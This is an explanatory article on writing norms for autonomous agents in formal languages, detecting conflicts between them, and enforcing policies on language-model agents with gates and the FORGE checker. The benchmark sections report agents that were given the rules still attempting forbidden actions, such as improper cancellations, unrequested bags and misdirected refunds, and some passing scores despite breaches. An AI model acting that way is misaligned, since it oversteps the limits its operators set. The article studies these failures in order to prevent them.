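# Machine-readable norms for autonomous agents: writing them and finding the conflicts between them

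## Norms, agents and conflicts: the basic terms

In computer science, a norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits an agent to act in a certain way under stated conditions. Researchers on multi-agent systems have written such rules in formal languages since the 1990s, at first for programs that trade, negotiate or share data with one another, and more recently for agents that run on large language models. If rules are written in a formal language rather than in the ordinary prose of a staff handbook, a program can compare them and report, before any agent starts work, those that no agent could obey together.

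### Agents, roles and an invented clinic

A software agent is a program that perceives its environment and acts on it. *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* (Santos, Zahn and colleagues, 2017) takes this definition from a standard textbook and defines a multi-agent system as several agents that work in one environment, share information and either cooperate or compete. A role is a position that an agent can occupy in such a system, such as buyer, carrier or member of a programme committee. Rules often attach to roles, so an agent with two roles takes on both sets of rules. These can conflict even when neither role is a problem on its own. Cholvy and Cuppens (1995) give the example, retold in the survey by Santos and colleagues, of a Christian soldier who must not kill as a Christian but must kill as a soldier under orders.

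Five norms for an invented clinic, where software agents handle the records, serve as the example from here on:

- **N1:** No agent may send health records outside the clinic.
- **N2:** The research agent must send the trial dataset to a partner university between 1 and 30 June.
- **N3:** The research agent may send de-identified records outside the clinic.
- **N4:** An agent that sends data outside the clinic must write to the audit store within 60 seconds.
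- **N5:** No agent may write to the audit store from 22:00 to 23:00.

The trial dataset and de-identified records both count as health records. The partner university is outside the clinic, which is obvious to a person, but a program cannot use this fact unless someone has written it down. All five rules seem reasonable. Three people who never met could have written N1, N2 and N5: a privacy officer the first, someone drafting a research contract the second, and someone setting up a nightly backup the third.

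### Norms and hard constraints

The clinic could achieve what N1 requires with a hard constraint instead of a norm, such as a mail gateway that drops every outgoing message containing a health record. An agent can break a norm but not a hard constraint. *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) includes this freedom in its definition of a normative multi-agent system, which represents its norms explicitly and lets agents decide whether to follow them.

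Norms are weaker than built-in constraints, but they are preferred mostly because of open systems, where different people design the agents independently and each agent pursues its own interests. Whoever runs such a system cannot change the agents' internal workings and can build constraints only into the infrastructure that they share. A gateway stops only what passes through it. It can block an act but cannot make a reluctant agent perform one, so it is of little use for obligations such as getting the trial dataset to the university by 30 June. A gateway that enforced N1 would also make N2 impossible to fulfil, although nobody at the clinic had decided that privacy should outrank the research contract.

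Norms leave that decision open, and an agent can take part in it. *Norm Refinement* (Kollingbaum, Norman and colleagues, 2006) describes an agent architecture called NoA, in which the planning process labels actions that would break a norm instead of discarding them. The agent then chooses whether to honour its norms or act against them, so violations will happen. *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (Braga, Haeulser and Santos, 2017) points out that an agent may break a norm because doing so serves its own goals better, so a set of norms also needs rules for what follows a violation. In practice, a clinic would probably want both a gateway for the transfers that must never happen and norms for everything that calls for judgement or action.

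### The parts of a norm

Researchers have not settled on one format for norms, but Santos and colleagues compared the formats in more than thirty publications and found three components in all of them: a deontic modality, a regulated behaviour and an addressee. The modality marks the norm as an obligation (O), a prohibition (F) or a permission (P). The addressee is the agent, role or organisation whose behaviour the norm regulates. A norm for an organisation binds the agents that play roles in it.

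A norm can regulate an act or a state of affairs, and the choice can determine whether it conflicts with another norm, even when the two versions sound nearly the same in English. N2 requires an act that conflicts with N1, because the research agent must send the dataset. If the contract had instead required a state, that the university hold the dataset by 30 June, the research agent could have asked a member of staff to carry a copy across town without violating N1, which binds only the software agents.

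Many formats add an activation condition, which is the event, state or time at which the norm starts to apply, and an expiry condition, at which it stops. A norm with neither always applies. An obligation's expiry condition usually also serves as its deadline. *Contextualized Institutions in Virtual Organizations* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) defines the deadline as the latest moment for compliance, after which the system records a violation. A prohibition has no such deadline, because it doesn't require anything to be done before it expires. N5, for example, stops applying at 23:00.

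A norm may also carry a sanction for violating it or a reward for fulfilling it. Li and colleagues treat a sanction as a separate norm whose activation condition is the violation. In their case study on food imports, a container terminal obliges carriers to move their goods out within two days of unloading, and a carrier that has not done so is obliged to pay a fine. Logicians call such an obligation contrary-to-duty because it applies only once someone has violated another duty.

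The clinic has no sanctions. Its norms come apart as follows:

| Norm | Modality | Addressee | Regulated act | Starts to apply | Stops applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | F | any agent | send health records outside the clinic | always applies | never |
| N2 | O | research agent | send the trial dataset to the partner university | 1 June | 30 June (deadline) |
| N3 | P | research agent | send de-identified records outside the clinic | always applies | never |
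| N4 | O | any agent | write to the audit store | when that agent sends data outside | 60 seconds later (deadline) |
| N5 | F | any agent | write to the audit store | 22:00 each day | 23:00 |

A formal language writes each row as a tuple, an ordered list in which the position of an item fixes its meaning. With the sanction in the last place, N2 becomes:

⟨O, research_agent, send(trial_dataset, partner_university), 1 June, 30 June, none⟩

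This tuple does not link "trial_dataset" to the health records of N1 or state that "partner_university" is outside the clinic. To a program these are only names, so the facts that relate them must come from elsewhere.

### A norm and the obligations it produces

When studying conflicts, it helps to distinguish norms from obligations, although people use the two terms almost interchangeably, usually without harm. Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, describe a norm as a link between a condition and a deontic consequence. The norm exists whether or not the condition holds, and the obligation arises when the condition holds and the norm applies.

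N4 shows the difference best. If the research agent sends three files out of the clinic in one afternoon, N4 remains a single norm but produces three obligations to write to the audit store, each with its own 60-second deadline. The agent may meet two of them and miss the third. *The Life and Times of Identified, Situated, and Conflicting Norms* calls these instances of the norm, each of which ends in fulfilment, violation or nullification. Nullification would occur if, for example, the clinic called off the trial on 10 June, since N2 would then no longer require anything.

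The distinction also allows a set of rules to contain a conflict without the whole set becoming nonsense. Governatori and Rotolo take two norms with the same condition *p*:

- *p* ⇒ O¬*q* (if *p* holds, the agent must refrain from *q*)
- *p* ⇒ P*q* (if *p* holds, the agent may do *q*)

A legal code can contain both lines, and many codes surely contain such pairs. But Governatori and Rotolo do not accept that both consequences hold at once when *p* comes true. Unless something establishes which norm is stronger, they draw neither conclusion. Norms can therefore conflict, but the obligations and permissions derived from them must be consistent. Traditional deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, cannot express this distinction because, as Pigozzi and van der Torre observe, it represents only the obligations and permissions and leaves out the norms behind them.

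### When compliance with both is impossible

Under the most common definition, two norms conflict if the addressee cannot comply with both. The literature calls this the impossibility-of-joint-compliance test. To apply it, one writes for each norm a statement that is true exactly when the addressee complies. For "*p* is obligatory" the statement is "*p* is done", and for "*p* is forbidden" it is "*p* is not done". The norms conflict if their statements cannot both be true.

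The statement for N1 is that no agent ever sends a health record outside the clinic. The statement for N2 is that the research agent sends the trial dataset to the partner university between 1 and 30 June. These statements contradict each other given that the trial dataset counts as health records and the university is outside the clinic. However clever or well-intentioned the research agent is, it will violate N1 if it sends the dataset and N2 if it does not.

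Kollingbaum and colleagues use much the same conflict in their main scenario. A research facility owes a company the analysis of some data and has promised to keep the data confidential. One provider would run the analysis for free but requires its users to publish their data. Another doesn't require this but charges more than the facility can afford. Here the conflict comes from a second contract, which the facility needs to fulfil the first.

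The test misses conflicts that involve permissions. N3 allows the research agent to send de-identified records outside but does not require it to do anything, so an agent that never sends a record has not disobeyed N3. N3 therefore yields no compliance statement to compare with N1, and the test reports no conflict. Yet N1 forbids what N3 allows, because de-identified records count as health records, and whoever wrote N3 presumably meant it to have some effect.

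Hill (1987), in *A functional taxonomy of normative conflict*, called the test inadequate for this reason. On his view, a conflict arises when one norm interferes with the intended functioning of another, whether or not anyone has to disobey. Braga and colleagues explain that he made this idea workable by replacing obedience with conformity and giving every permission two conformity statements, one for the agent that uses the permission and one for the agent that does not. N1 is incompatible with the statement that the research agent uses N3, but compatible with the statement that the agent does not use it.

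Hill's definition covers more conflicts than the test of whether two statements can both be true, but it is harder to apply. The test needs only logic, while Hill's definition requires knowing what a norm was meant to achieve, which a program can learn only from what was written down. This is presumably why much of the work on automatic checking uses fixed patterns of modalities (O against F, P against F) and does not consider function.

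### Strong and weak, direct and indirect

Li and colleagues call a conflict between an obligation and a prohibition strong, and one between a permission and a prohibition weak. N1 is therefore in strong conflict with N2 and in weak conflict with N3, because the research agent can avoid violating N1 by not using its permission. An obligation can also conflict with a permission. Braga and colleagues give the example of a bidding protocol in which all agents must bid but an agent is allowed not to. Obliging an agent to bid means forbidding it not to, so this is also a weak conflict, and the agent can avoid a violation by bidding.

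In the food-import study, Li and colleagues tested norms from the European Union, the Dutch government and a terminal company against four sequences of events. They found five strong conflicts and one weak one. The weak conflict concerned the place of inspection. The Dutch rules let carriers of certified food choose it, but the EU rules, as the study modelled them, forbid the choice for all food. In one of the strong conflicts, the EU rules required the food authority to inspect the goods, while the Dutch rules prohibited a second inspection after customs had made one. There was no conflict for uncertified beef at one of the terminals.

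The pairing of modalities is a slightly rough guide to the type of conflict. Li and colleagues count a conflict as strong whenever both norms are in force and concern the same event, and they write that it "must lead to violation". A deadline can leave the agent a way to comply, however. Suppose an agent at the clinic sends a file at 22:59:30. For half a minute, N4 obliges it to write to the audit store and N5 forbids it to, which fits their definition. But the agent can wait until 23:00 and write then, with 30 seconds to spare, without violating either norm. From here on, "strong conflict" therefore means that no behaviour complies with all the norms. "Weak conflict" means a clash between a permission and a prohibition that an agent can avoid by not using the permission.

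The literature is not always careful about weak conflicts. Santos and colleagues write in their introduction that an agent in a conflict breaks a norm whatever it does, and they include conflicts between permissions and prohibitions. They later explain that an agent can avoid a violation in these cases by leaving the permission unused. The later account is correct for the agent, but a weak conflict may still harm the clinic. A cautious research agent will never share de-identified records, so the clinic loses whatever benefit N3 was supposed to bring. A bolder agent will share them and violate N1. Most human readers would treat N3 as an exception to N1 because it is more specific, but neither norm is written that way. In *Reasoning With and About Normative Conflicts*, van Berkel and Straßer (2025) treat specificity as a separate type of conflict, alongside dilemmas and contrary-to-duty cases.

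Conflicts also differ in how much a checker must know to detect them. A direct conflict is visible from the norms alone, because they name the same act and the same addressee. If the clinic also forbade the research agent to send the trial dataset to the partner university, that rule would directly conflict with N2, and a program could detect the conflict by comparing the two tuples item by item. Detecting an indirect conflict also requires knowledge of the domain. Santos and colleagues give the pattern as O*q* and F*p*, where doing *q* implies doing *p*. In the clinic example, *q* is sending the trial dataset to the university and *p* is sending health records outside the clinic.

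The conflict between N1 and N2 is therefore indirect and strong, and the one between N1 and N3 is indirect and weak. A checker without the facts about health records would miss both conflicts. Two obligations can also conflict indirectly if they require acts that one agent cannot perform at the same time. A checker cannot detect such a conflict from the modalities alone and needs a recorded fact that the acts exclude each other.

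### A clash of terminology

Some authors use "conflict" and "inconsistency" in opposite senses. Santos and colleagues report that Elhag and colleagues speak of a conflict when one norm obliges what another forbids, and of an inconsistency when one norm permits what another forbids. In their work on NoA, Kollingbaum and Norman call an act that is both permitted and forbidden a conflict, and an act that is both obligatory and forbidden an inconsistency. A title like *Resolving conflict and inconsistency in norm-regulated virtual organizations* is therefore ambiguous until the reader finds the paper's definitions.

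Even those definitions may not hold throughout. In *Norm Refinement*, Kollingbaum and colleagues call the clash between the duty to publish data and the ban on disclosing it a conflict, though by their own convention it would be an inconsistency. Governatori and Rotolo use the terms in another way, closer to that of logicians in general, so that norms can conflict without being inconsistent. "Strong" and "weak" are safer but can still confuse, because Kollingbaum and colleagues also apply them to consistency. They call an obligation strongly consistent if every way of fulfilling it respects the other norms, weakly consistent if at least one way does, and inconsistent if none does. Only an obligation that is inconsistent in this sense is in strong conflict with another norm.

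### Design time and runtime

A check can take place at design time, before the agents start to act, or at runtime, while they are acting. A check can find the conflict between N1 and N2 in May, as soon as somebody has written down the norms and the facts about health records. The conflict is easy to fix then, because the people responsible can still amend the privacy rule or the research contract before any agent has to choose which one to break.

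Conflict between N4 and N5 is harder to judge in advance. If no agent ever sends anything late in the evening, they will never conflict. But if the research agent sends a file at 22:15, it has until 22:16 to write to an audit store that stays closed until 23:00. The two norms, which were compatible all day, are then in strong conflict. A check at design time can report that this might happen, but the conflict can be confirmed only at runtime, when the agent has less than a minute to deal with it.

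Researchers disagree about how far design-time checking can go. Kollingbaum and colleagues argue that designers cannot guarantee freedom from conflict even in simple scenarios, and that equipping agents to handle conflicts is better engineering than trying to foresee every exceptional situation. According to Santos and colleagues, Gaertner and colleagues proved in 2007 that ensuring freedom from conflict at design time is computationally intractable in a model where agents' actions keep creating new obligations, prohibitions and permissions. Intractable here means that the work grows too fast with the size of the system to be practical in general. Both arguments concern guaranteeing that no conflict will ever arise, so they do not justify leaving the conflict between N1 and N2 for the research agent to discover in June.

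## Deciding which rules to write in a formal language

A program can find the conflict between N1 and N2 in May only if someone has already written both norms, and the facts about health records, in a form it can process. This takes skilled work, which would be wasted on some rules. A real clinic's handbook might range from "never send records outside" to "be considerate towards anxious patients". Whoever deploys agents there has to choose which rules to formalise and which to leave in prose for a language model to interpret.

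### What a formal norm provides

Some of the benefit of writing rules in a formal language comes before any agent runs. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) write policies as if-then rules and note that a program can search them for contradictions between what they allow and what they deny, for redundant rules, and for the conditions under which a sensitive action would go through. The search may be incomplete when rules refer back to themselves, but it can reveal unexpected effects while the policy writers still have time to change the rules.

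Once the agents are running, a program that applies a formal norm makes the same decision whenever it receives the same facts, and it can record why. AgenticRei, a prototype described in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026), logs the rule that matched and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) of the policy in force, so an investigator can later establish which version applied. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file format for the same purpose. Each set of rules has a version number and dates of validity, and an auditor can compare two versions line by line.

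Formal norms also help with duties that arise after an act. Much access-control software decides only whether an act may go ahead, so it can't enforce N4, which requires the agent to do something afterwards. AgenticRei registers such a duty with its deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it. At the clinic, sending a file at 14:00:00 would create a duty due at 14:01:00, and writing the entry to the audit store would fulfil it. If N4 existed only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, the clinic might not learn of a missed entry until someone needed it months later.

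### What it costs

Palumbo and colleagues formalised airline and retail policies as several dozen rules each, and whoever wrote the rules had to understand both the business and the formal language. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) object that hand-written checks only move the bottleneck from the model to the engineer who writes and maintains them.

Maintaining formal rules also takes work, which is easier to overlook. A rule that lists every type of record it covers goes out of date as soon as the clinic adds another type. Joshi and colleagues recommend writing such a rule once for a whole class of records, so that the clinic only has to add each new type to the ontology. This saves work, but someone then has to maintain the ontology.

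Vague terms are harder to formalize. Suppose the clinic's agents must answer patients "within a reasonable time". The clinic could replace the phrase with 48 hours, but that is much too long for chest pain and needlessly strict for a question about parking. The rule could instead call a classifier, a statistical model that sorts messages by urgency, as Palumbo and colleagues allow. But the program would then turn an uncertain estimate into a yes or no, and the rule would be only as dependable as the estimate. The clinic could also keep the phrase and let a person or a language model interpret it.

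A wrongly formalised rule can do more harm than none, because people trust it. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, warns that a rule which misses a class of harmful actions yields a system that is "auditable against the wrong specification". Suppose someone at the clinic labels the trial dataset "research data" but forgets to label it as health records too. The checker will then report no conflict between N1 and N2. In June the research agent will send the dataset, and the log will record the transfer as permitted, citing a rule and its version number.

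### Governing by prose

The companies that train large language models write the rules for the models' general behaviour in prose. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company has reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

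OpenAI also ranks instructions by their source. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users steer the model within the limits set by both. The principles are ranked too. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, only the Model Spec can contain root-level instructions, users can explicitly override user-level principles, and guidelines are weak defaults that can give way without an explicit request. Anthropic's counterpart for its Claude models is a written constitution. According to thezvi, it relies on character and virtue, while the Model Spec relies on principles and rules of action.

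A fixed set of norms would do this job badly. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* retells an example from the Model Spec in which a user has asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should ask whether he means it and place the order if he confirms. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it should order them without asking. A norm that forbids ordering sweets would block the cupcakes. A norm that forbids ordering them on impulse has the right condition, but no database records which orders are impulsive. The user could add exceptions for school events, birthdays and guests, but there would still be cases they didn't cover.

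According to Clubic, OpenAI reasons that models which apply instructions word for word fail in unforeseen situations, while models which secretly decide what a user really wants become paternalistic. This argument is much weaker for the clinic's research agent, which rarely meets unforeseen situations, than for a general-purpose assistant, which meets them all day.

The Model Spec contains limits that would make good formal norms. Before booking a business trip to London, the model should propose fixed limits, in Clubic's example a budget of 4,000 dollars and 24 hours to finish, and it must never exceed them, even if doing so would serve the user. A program can check both numbers. Permission to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under 5,000 dollars is less clear-cut, because the model must still stop in some cases that depend on the supplier's bank details. Since one document can contain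 both kinds of rule, it is best to choose between prose and formal language rule by rule.

Prose has weaknesses even where it is the better choice. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the document. It is also hard to tell what an amendment changes. In the October revision, OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects from root level to user level. Thezvi regrets the move but reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. If the norms were formal, a program could compare the decisions under both versions. Thezvi also observes that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples do not show what the model should do in a hard case, because several considerations already settle the answer.

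### Testing agents on a written policy

Many companies put a policy in their agent's prompt, the text that a model receives before it starts, and rely on the model to follow it. The usual test of how well this works is *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In the airline part, the agent has a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, with six tools that read it and six that change it. The agent's prompt contains the airline's policy, which, for example, allows cancellations only for certain fares, times and reasons. A second language model plays the customer and follows a script that the agent cannot see.

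At the end, a program compares the database with the state that a correct solution would have produced. For some tasks it also checks whether the agent gave the customer the required information. Because agents are inconsistent, researchers repeat each task and report pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent solves a task in three of four attempts, that task scores 75% on pass^1 and 0% on pass^4.

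The simulated customers are a source of error. When Barres and colleagues had people read the conversations, they found customer mistakes in 47% of the airline conversations and 40% of the retail ones. The mistake made the task impossible in 13% of the airline conversations and 12% of the retail ones, so an agent's failure in those cases is not evidence about whether it followed the policy.

A good score does not prove compliance either. Palumbo and colleagues searched 1,368 retail trials for breaches of two rules that the benchmark does not score directly. In 17 trials the agent had looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of these still received full marks. In three others the agent changed an address after modifying the order's items, which the policy forbids, and all three received full marks because the database ended up in the right state.

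When an agent breaks the policy, the tools often report no error. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran the airline tasks with gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In 78% of the failures, the database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. The airline's tools accept any well-formed request, so the cancellation tool will cancel a reservation even when the policy forbids it.

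One ambiguous English sentence in a policy can greatly change how many violations are counted. Yu and colleagues found that an agent with 26 billion parameters and no safeguard besides its prompt broke its policy in 66.3% of the calls that changed airline data under the stricter reading of the clause on customer confirmation, and in 36.8% under a looser reading.

### Hand-written gates

Reddy and colleagues put "gates" between the agent and the tools. A gate is a short function that receives the proposed call and the current database and allows the call or rejects it with a reason. After a rejection, the agent can try something else. The gates use no language model. If a gate crashes, the call goes through, so a bug in the gate does not stop legitimate work, but it does leave the policy unenforced for that call.

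Adding four gates raised gpt-4o-mini's success rate on the 50 airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%, over 250 trials per condition. A repetition with new random seeds and 750 trials per condition gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Consistency improved more, with pass^5 rising from 8% to 26%. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something.

To see whether the gates blocked the right calls, Reddy and colleagues compared each rejection with the benchmark's reference solution. They included a fifth gate, for basic-economy fares, that they had left out of the main set:

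| Gate | Calls blocked | Rightly | Wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must meet the conditions | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Basic-economy restrictions | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Number of passengers cannot change | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The baggage gate was wrong 95% of the time, and because it was a deterministic program, it was wrong in the same way every time. Reddy and colleagues credit nearly the whole gain to the cancellation gate. But when they removed that gate from the set of five, success fell by only 2 points, and it rose when they removed any of the others, so how much each gate contributed is not very clear.

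The cancellation gate was most useful against false information. In one task the customer lies about the circumstances to get a cancellation. The agent succeeded in 16 of 16 runs with the gate, and no configuration without it succeeded more than once in 16, because the gate checked the reservation instead of relying on the customer's story. In another task the agent kept proposing calls that the gate rejected and never found a permitted solution.

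The same gates raised GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, from 61.2% to 71.6%. That experiment ran five trials per task and was not repeated, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. Reddy and colleagues also note that they wrote the gates from the same policy and tested them on the same tasks, and that they did not try stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt. In the retail part, where the tools already refuse most forbidden requests, gates brought no gain on the eight tasks tested. An organisation that controls its own tools may do better to build such checks into them as hard constraints.

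### FORGE

Palumbo and colleagues tested a more general system on newer models. FORGE, which first circulated under the name PCAS, takes its rules in Datalog, a language of facts and if-then rules. N1 could look like this:

```
Deny(a) :- Sends(a, record, recipient),
           HealthRecord(record),
           Outside(recipient).
```

The program denies action *a* if all three conditions on the right hold. FORGE also keeps a graph of which messages and tool results may have influenced each action, so a rule can depend on what happened earlier in the conversation. Before each tool call, FORGE derives everything that follows from the rules and the known facts, and it blocks the call if the results include a denial.

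The experiment covered 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, with four trials per task for each of three models, once with FORGE and once without. All the agents had the full policy in their prompts. The success rates (pass^1) were:

| Model | Airline, prompt only | Airline, with FORGE | Retail, prompt only | Retail, with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
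| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| Average | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |

All three models now have successors, so these percentages are out of date. The blocked calls are more informative about compliance. FORGE denied at least one call in 68 of 600 airline trials and in 131 of 1,368 retail trials, roughly one in ten in both cases. These were strong models that had been given the rules, yet they tried to cancel reservations that did not qualify, add bags that nobody had asked for and send refunds to the wrong account. In about four fifths of the trials with a denial, the agent still completed the task. The median decision took under a millisecond, and the checks increased average running time by less than 7%.

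Gemini's small losses are probably noise. FORGE blocked Gemini in only two of the 50 airline tasks, and Gemini's score also slipped on the 48 tasks where FORGE never intervened. The average gains are modest and much smaller than results on selected tasks would suggest. An earlier experiment with FORGE on six chosen tasks, which Yu and colleagues cite, showed a rise from 58% to 98%.

A denial shows a violation only if the Datalog rule matches the written policy, and the match is not perfect. For example, the airline's agents must obtain the customer's explicit confirmation before changing a booking, but the formal version accepts a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation, even one about a different reservation. Both policies also forbid more than one tool call at a time. Palumbo and colleagues did not formalise this rule, and the agents broke it in about a third of the airline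 turns in which they used tools, with or without FORGE. FORGE guarantees only that actions denied by its formal rules will not execute, provided that every action passes through it and the facts it receives are accurate.

### What official bodies ask for

Public authorities have begun to ask for some of what formal norms provide, but apparently not for formal norms themselves. Joshi and colleagues, who favour a formal policy language, review the guidance. A joint advisory from the US agencies CISA and NSA and their foreign partners recommends evaluating policy at each call an agent makes, not only when the agent starts, and keeping a durable record of what the agent did and under whose authority. Gates and FORGE meet the first recommendation, and a log like AgenticRei's partly meets the second.

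Banks have less guidance on how to control their agents. In April 2026, three US regulators (the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC) issued SR 26-2, their guidance on model risk. Joshi and colleagues report that its third footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, though each bank remains responsible for governing the excluded systems. NIST, the US standards institute, has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which Joshi and colleagues take as a sign that standards for agents are still being developed.

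Older frameworks leave the same gap. Mavračić points out that NIST's general framework for AI risk and the EU's AI Act specify what an organisation must document or control, but not how to represent it in machine-readable form. An organisation that formalises its rules now is making an engineering choice and may have to adapt the result to whatever standard emerges.

### A procedure for sorting rules

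The experiments suggest asking about each rule how observable the act is, how precise the condition is and how costly a violation would be.

1. **Can a program observe the act?** The act has to pass through a tool call, a message or a log entry with fields that a program can read. If it doesn't, either change the system so that it does or leave the rule in prose.
2. **Can a program decide the condition from recorded data?** A cheap test is to give two colleagues the same ten cases and ask them separately whether the rule applies. If they disagree, a program has no correct answer to compute. Look for a precise part of the rule that can be formalised separately, and leave the rest in prose.
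3. **What would a violation cost, and what would a wrong refusal cost?** If a violation does damage that nobody can undo, block the act beforehand. If someone can repair the damage, it may be enough to let the act go ahead and raise an alert. If a violation costs less than maintaining the rule, prose will do.

A checker can compare only formalised norms. A rule that concerns the same acts as a formal norm is therefore worth formalising, even if it would not be otherwise. If N3 stays in prose, for example, the checker cannot report its weak conflict with N1.

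Here is the procedure applied to N1, N4 and two further rules that a clinic might have:

| Rule | Observable act? | Precise condition? | Cost of a violation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1: no health records outside the clinic | Yes | Yes, once records and recipients have types | High, and nobody can undo it | Formalise, and block the act |
| N4: write to the audit store within 60 seconds | Yes | Yes | Moderate | Formalise as a duty with a deadline, and raise an alert |
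| Move an appointment only for a good reason, and tell the patient | Yes | Only in part | Moderate | Split |
| Be considerate towards anxious patients | Only the message itself | No | Varies | Leave in prose |

N1 is the clearest case, though the clinic should settle its conflict with N2 before it switches the block on.

The rule on appointments requires the booking agent to have a good reason for moving an appointment and to tell the patient about the move. A program can easily check whether the patient received a message after the move, and it can require the agent to enter a reason. Deciding whether the reason is good takes judgement, so the clinic could write guidance with examples and have a member of staff review the entries once a week.

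The rule about anxious patients should stay in prose even though it matters. A program has access to every message but has no field for whether the message is considerate. The clinic could substitute a norm such as requiring the word "sorry" in every message that contains a bad result, but an agent could satisfy that norm and still send someone a cancer diagnosis at eleven at night.

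## Choosing a logic that can hold conflicting duties

To formalise N1 and N2, the clinic needs a logic that determines what follows from them. The best-known deontic logic is a poor choice because it rules out conflicting obligations. Logicians have proposed many alternatives, which differ a good deal in what happens when two norms conflict.

### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic grew out of work that G. H. von Wright published in 1951. It adds one operator to ordinary propositional logic, O, which means "it is obligatory that". With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "if ... then", the other two modalities are abbreviations:

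- F*p* (*p* is forbidden) stands for O¬*p*.
- P*p* (*p* is permitted) stands for ¬O¬*p*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists two axioms and one rule for O:

- **K:** O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If a conditional is obligatory and its first part is too, then so is its second part.
- **D:** O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- **Necessitation:** Every theorem is obligatory.

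Possible worlds are the usual way to picture this. Some worlds are acceptable relative to ours, and O*p* is true if *p* holds in all of them. Axiom D is then the assumption that at least one world is always acceptable.

Two further principles follow from K and necessitation. By inheritance, if *p* → *q* is a theorem, then O*p* implies O*q*. By aggregation, O*p* and O*q* together imply O(*p* ∧ *q*).

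For the clinic, let *s* mean that an agent sends health records outside, and *d* that the research agent sends the trial dataset to the partner university. The clinic also has to add the domain fact *d* → *s* as an axiom. The conflict then takes five lines:

1. O¬*s* (N1)
2. O*d* (N2)
3. *d* → *s* (domain fact)
4. O*s* (from 2 and 3, by inheritance)
5. ¬O¬*s* (from 4, by D)

Lines 1 and 5 contradict each other, and in ordinary logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. A program could therefore prove both that the research agent must delete all patient records and that it must not delete them.

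A checker could still use the contradiction as a sign of conflict, but the clinic could not tell from it which norms were responsible or whether the conflict was strong or weak. For example, N1 and N3 conflict only weakly, but they also produce a contradiction. Since P is defined through O, N3 means that there is no obligation to refrain from sending de-identified records, while N1 implies that there is one.

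### Dropping axiom D

An obvious repair is to drop D, so that O*p* and O¬*p* can both be true. This does not help for long:

1. O*p* (first duty)
2. O¬*p* (second duty)
3. O(*p* ∧ ¬*p*) (from 1 and 2, by aggregation)
4. (*p* ∧ ¬*p*) → *q* (a theorem of ordinary logic)
5. O(*p* ∧ ¬*p*) → O*q* (from 4, by inheritance)
6. O*q* (from 3 and 5)

Here *q* can be anything, so one conflict makes every act obligatory. Logicians call this deontic explosion. In terms of possible worlds, without D a situation can have no acceptable worlds, and any statement then holds trivially in all of them.

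Line 3 is odd in itself, because nobody at the clinic ordered an agent to both send the dataset and not send it. McNamara (2010) notes in *Collapse of Conflicts into Impossible Obligations* that two conflicting obligations become equivalent to a single obligation to do something impossible.

Logicians have tried to stop the derivation at each of its steps. Some give up aggregation (line 3), some adopt a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything (line 4), and some restrict inheritance (line 5). All three repairs also block harmless conclusions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone with two conflicting appointments must also visit Tom and, if he visits Tom, must give Tom a letter. He plainly ought to give Tom the letter, but this does not follow under any of the three repairs. Adaptive logics avoid most of the loss by suspending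 the suspect principles only for obligations that actually conflict.

### Duties that arise from a violation

Standard deontic logic also fails where the norms do not conflict at all. The clinic might want a rule for what an agent must do after it has broken N1, such as informing the patients. In 1963 Roderick Chisholm showed how hard it is to represent such contrary-to-duty obligations, with four sentences about a man called Jones:

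1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. A good formalisation should preserve both properties. With *g* for going and *t* for telling, sentence 1 becomes O*g* and sentence 4 becomes ¬*g*. In the other two, O can apply to the whole conditional or only to its second part:

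| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| O(*g* → *t*) | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | O*t* and O¬*t* both follow, against D |
| O(*g* → *t*) | O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| *g* → O*t* | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |

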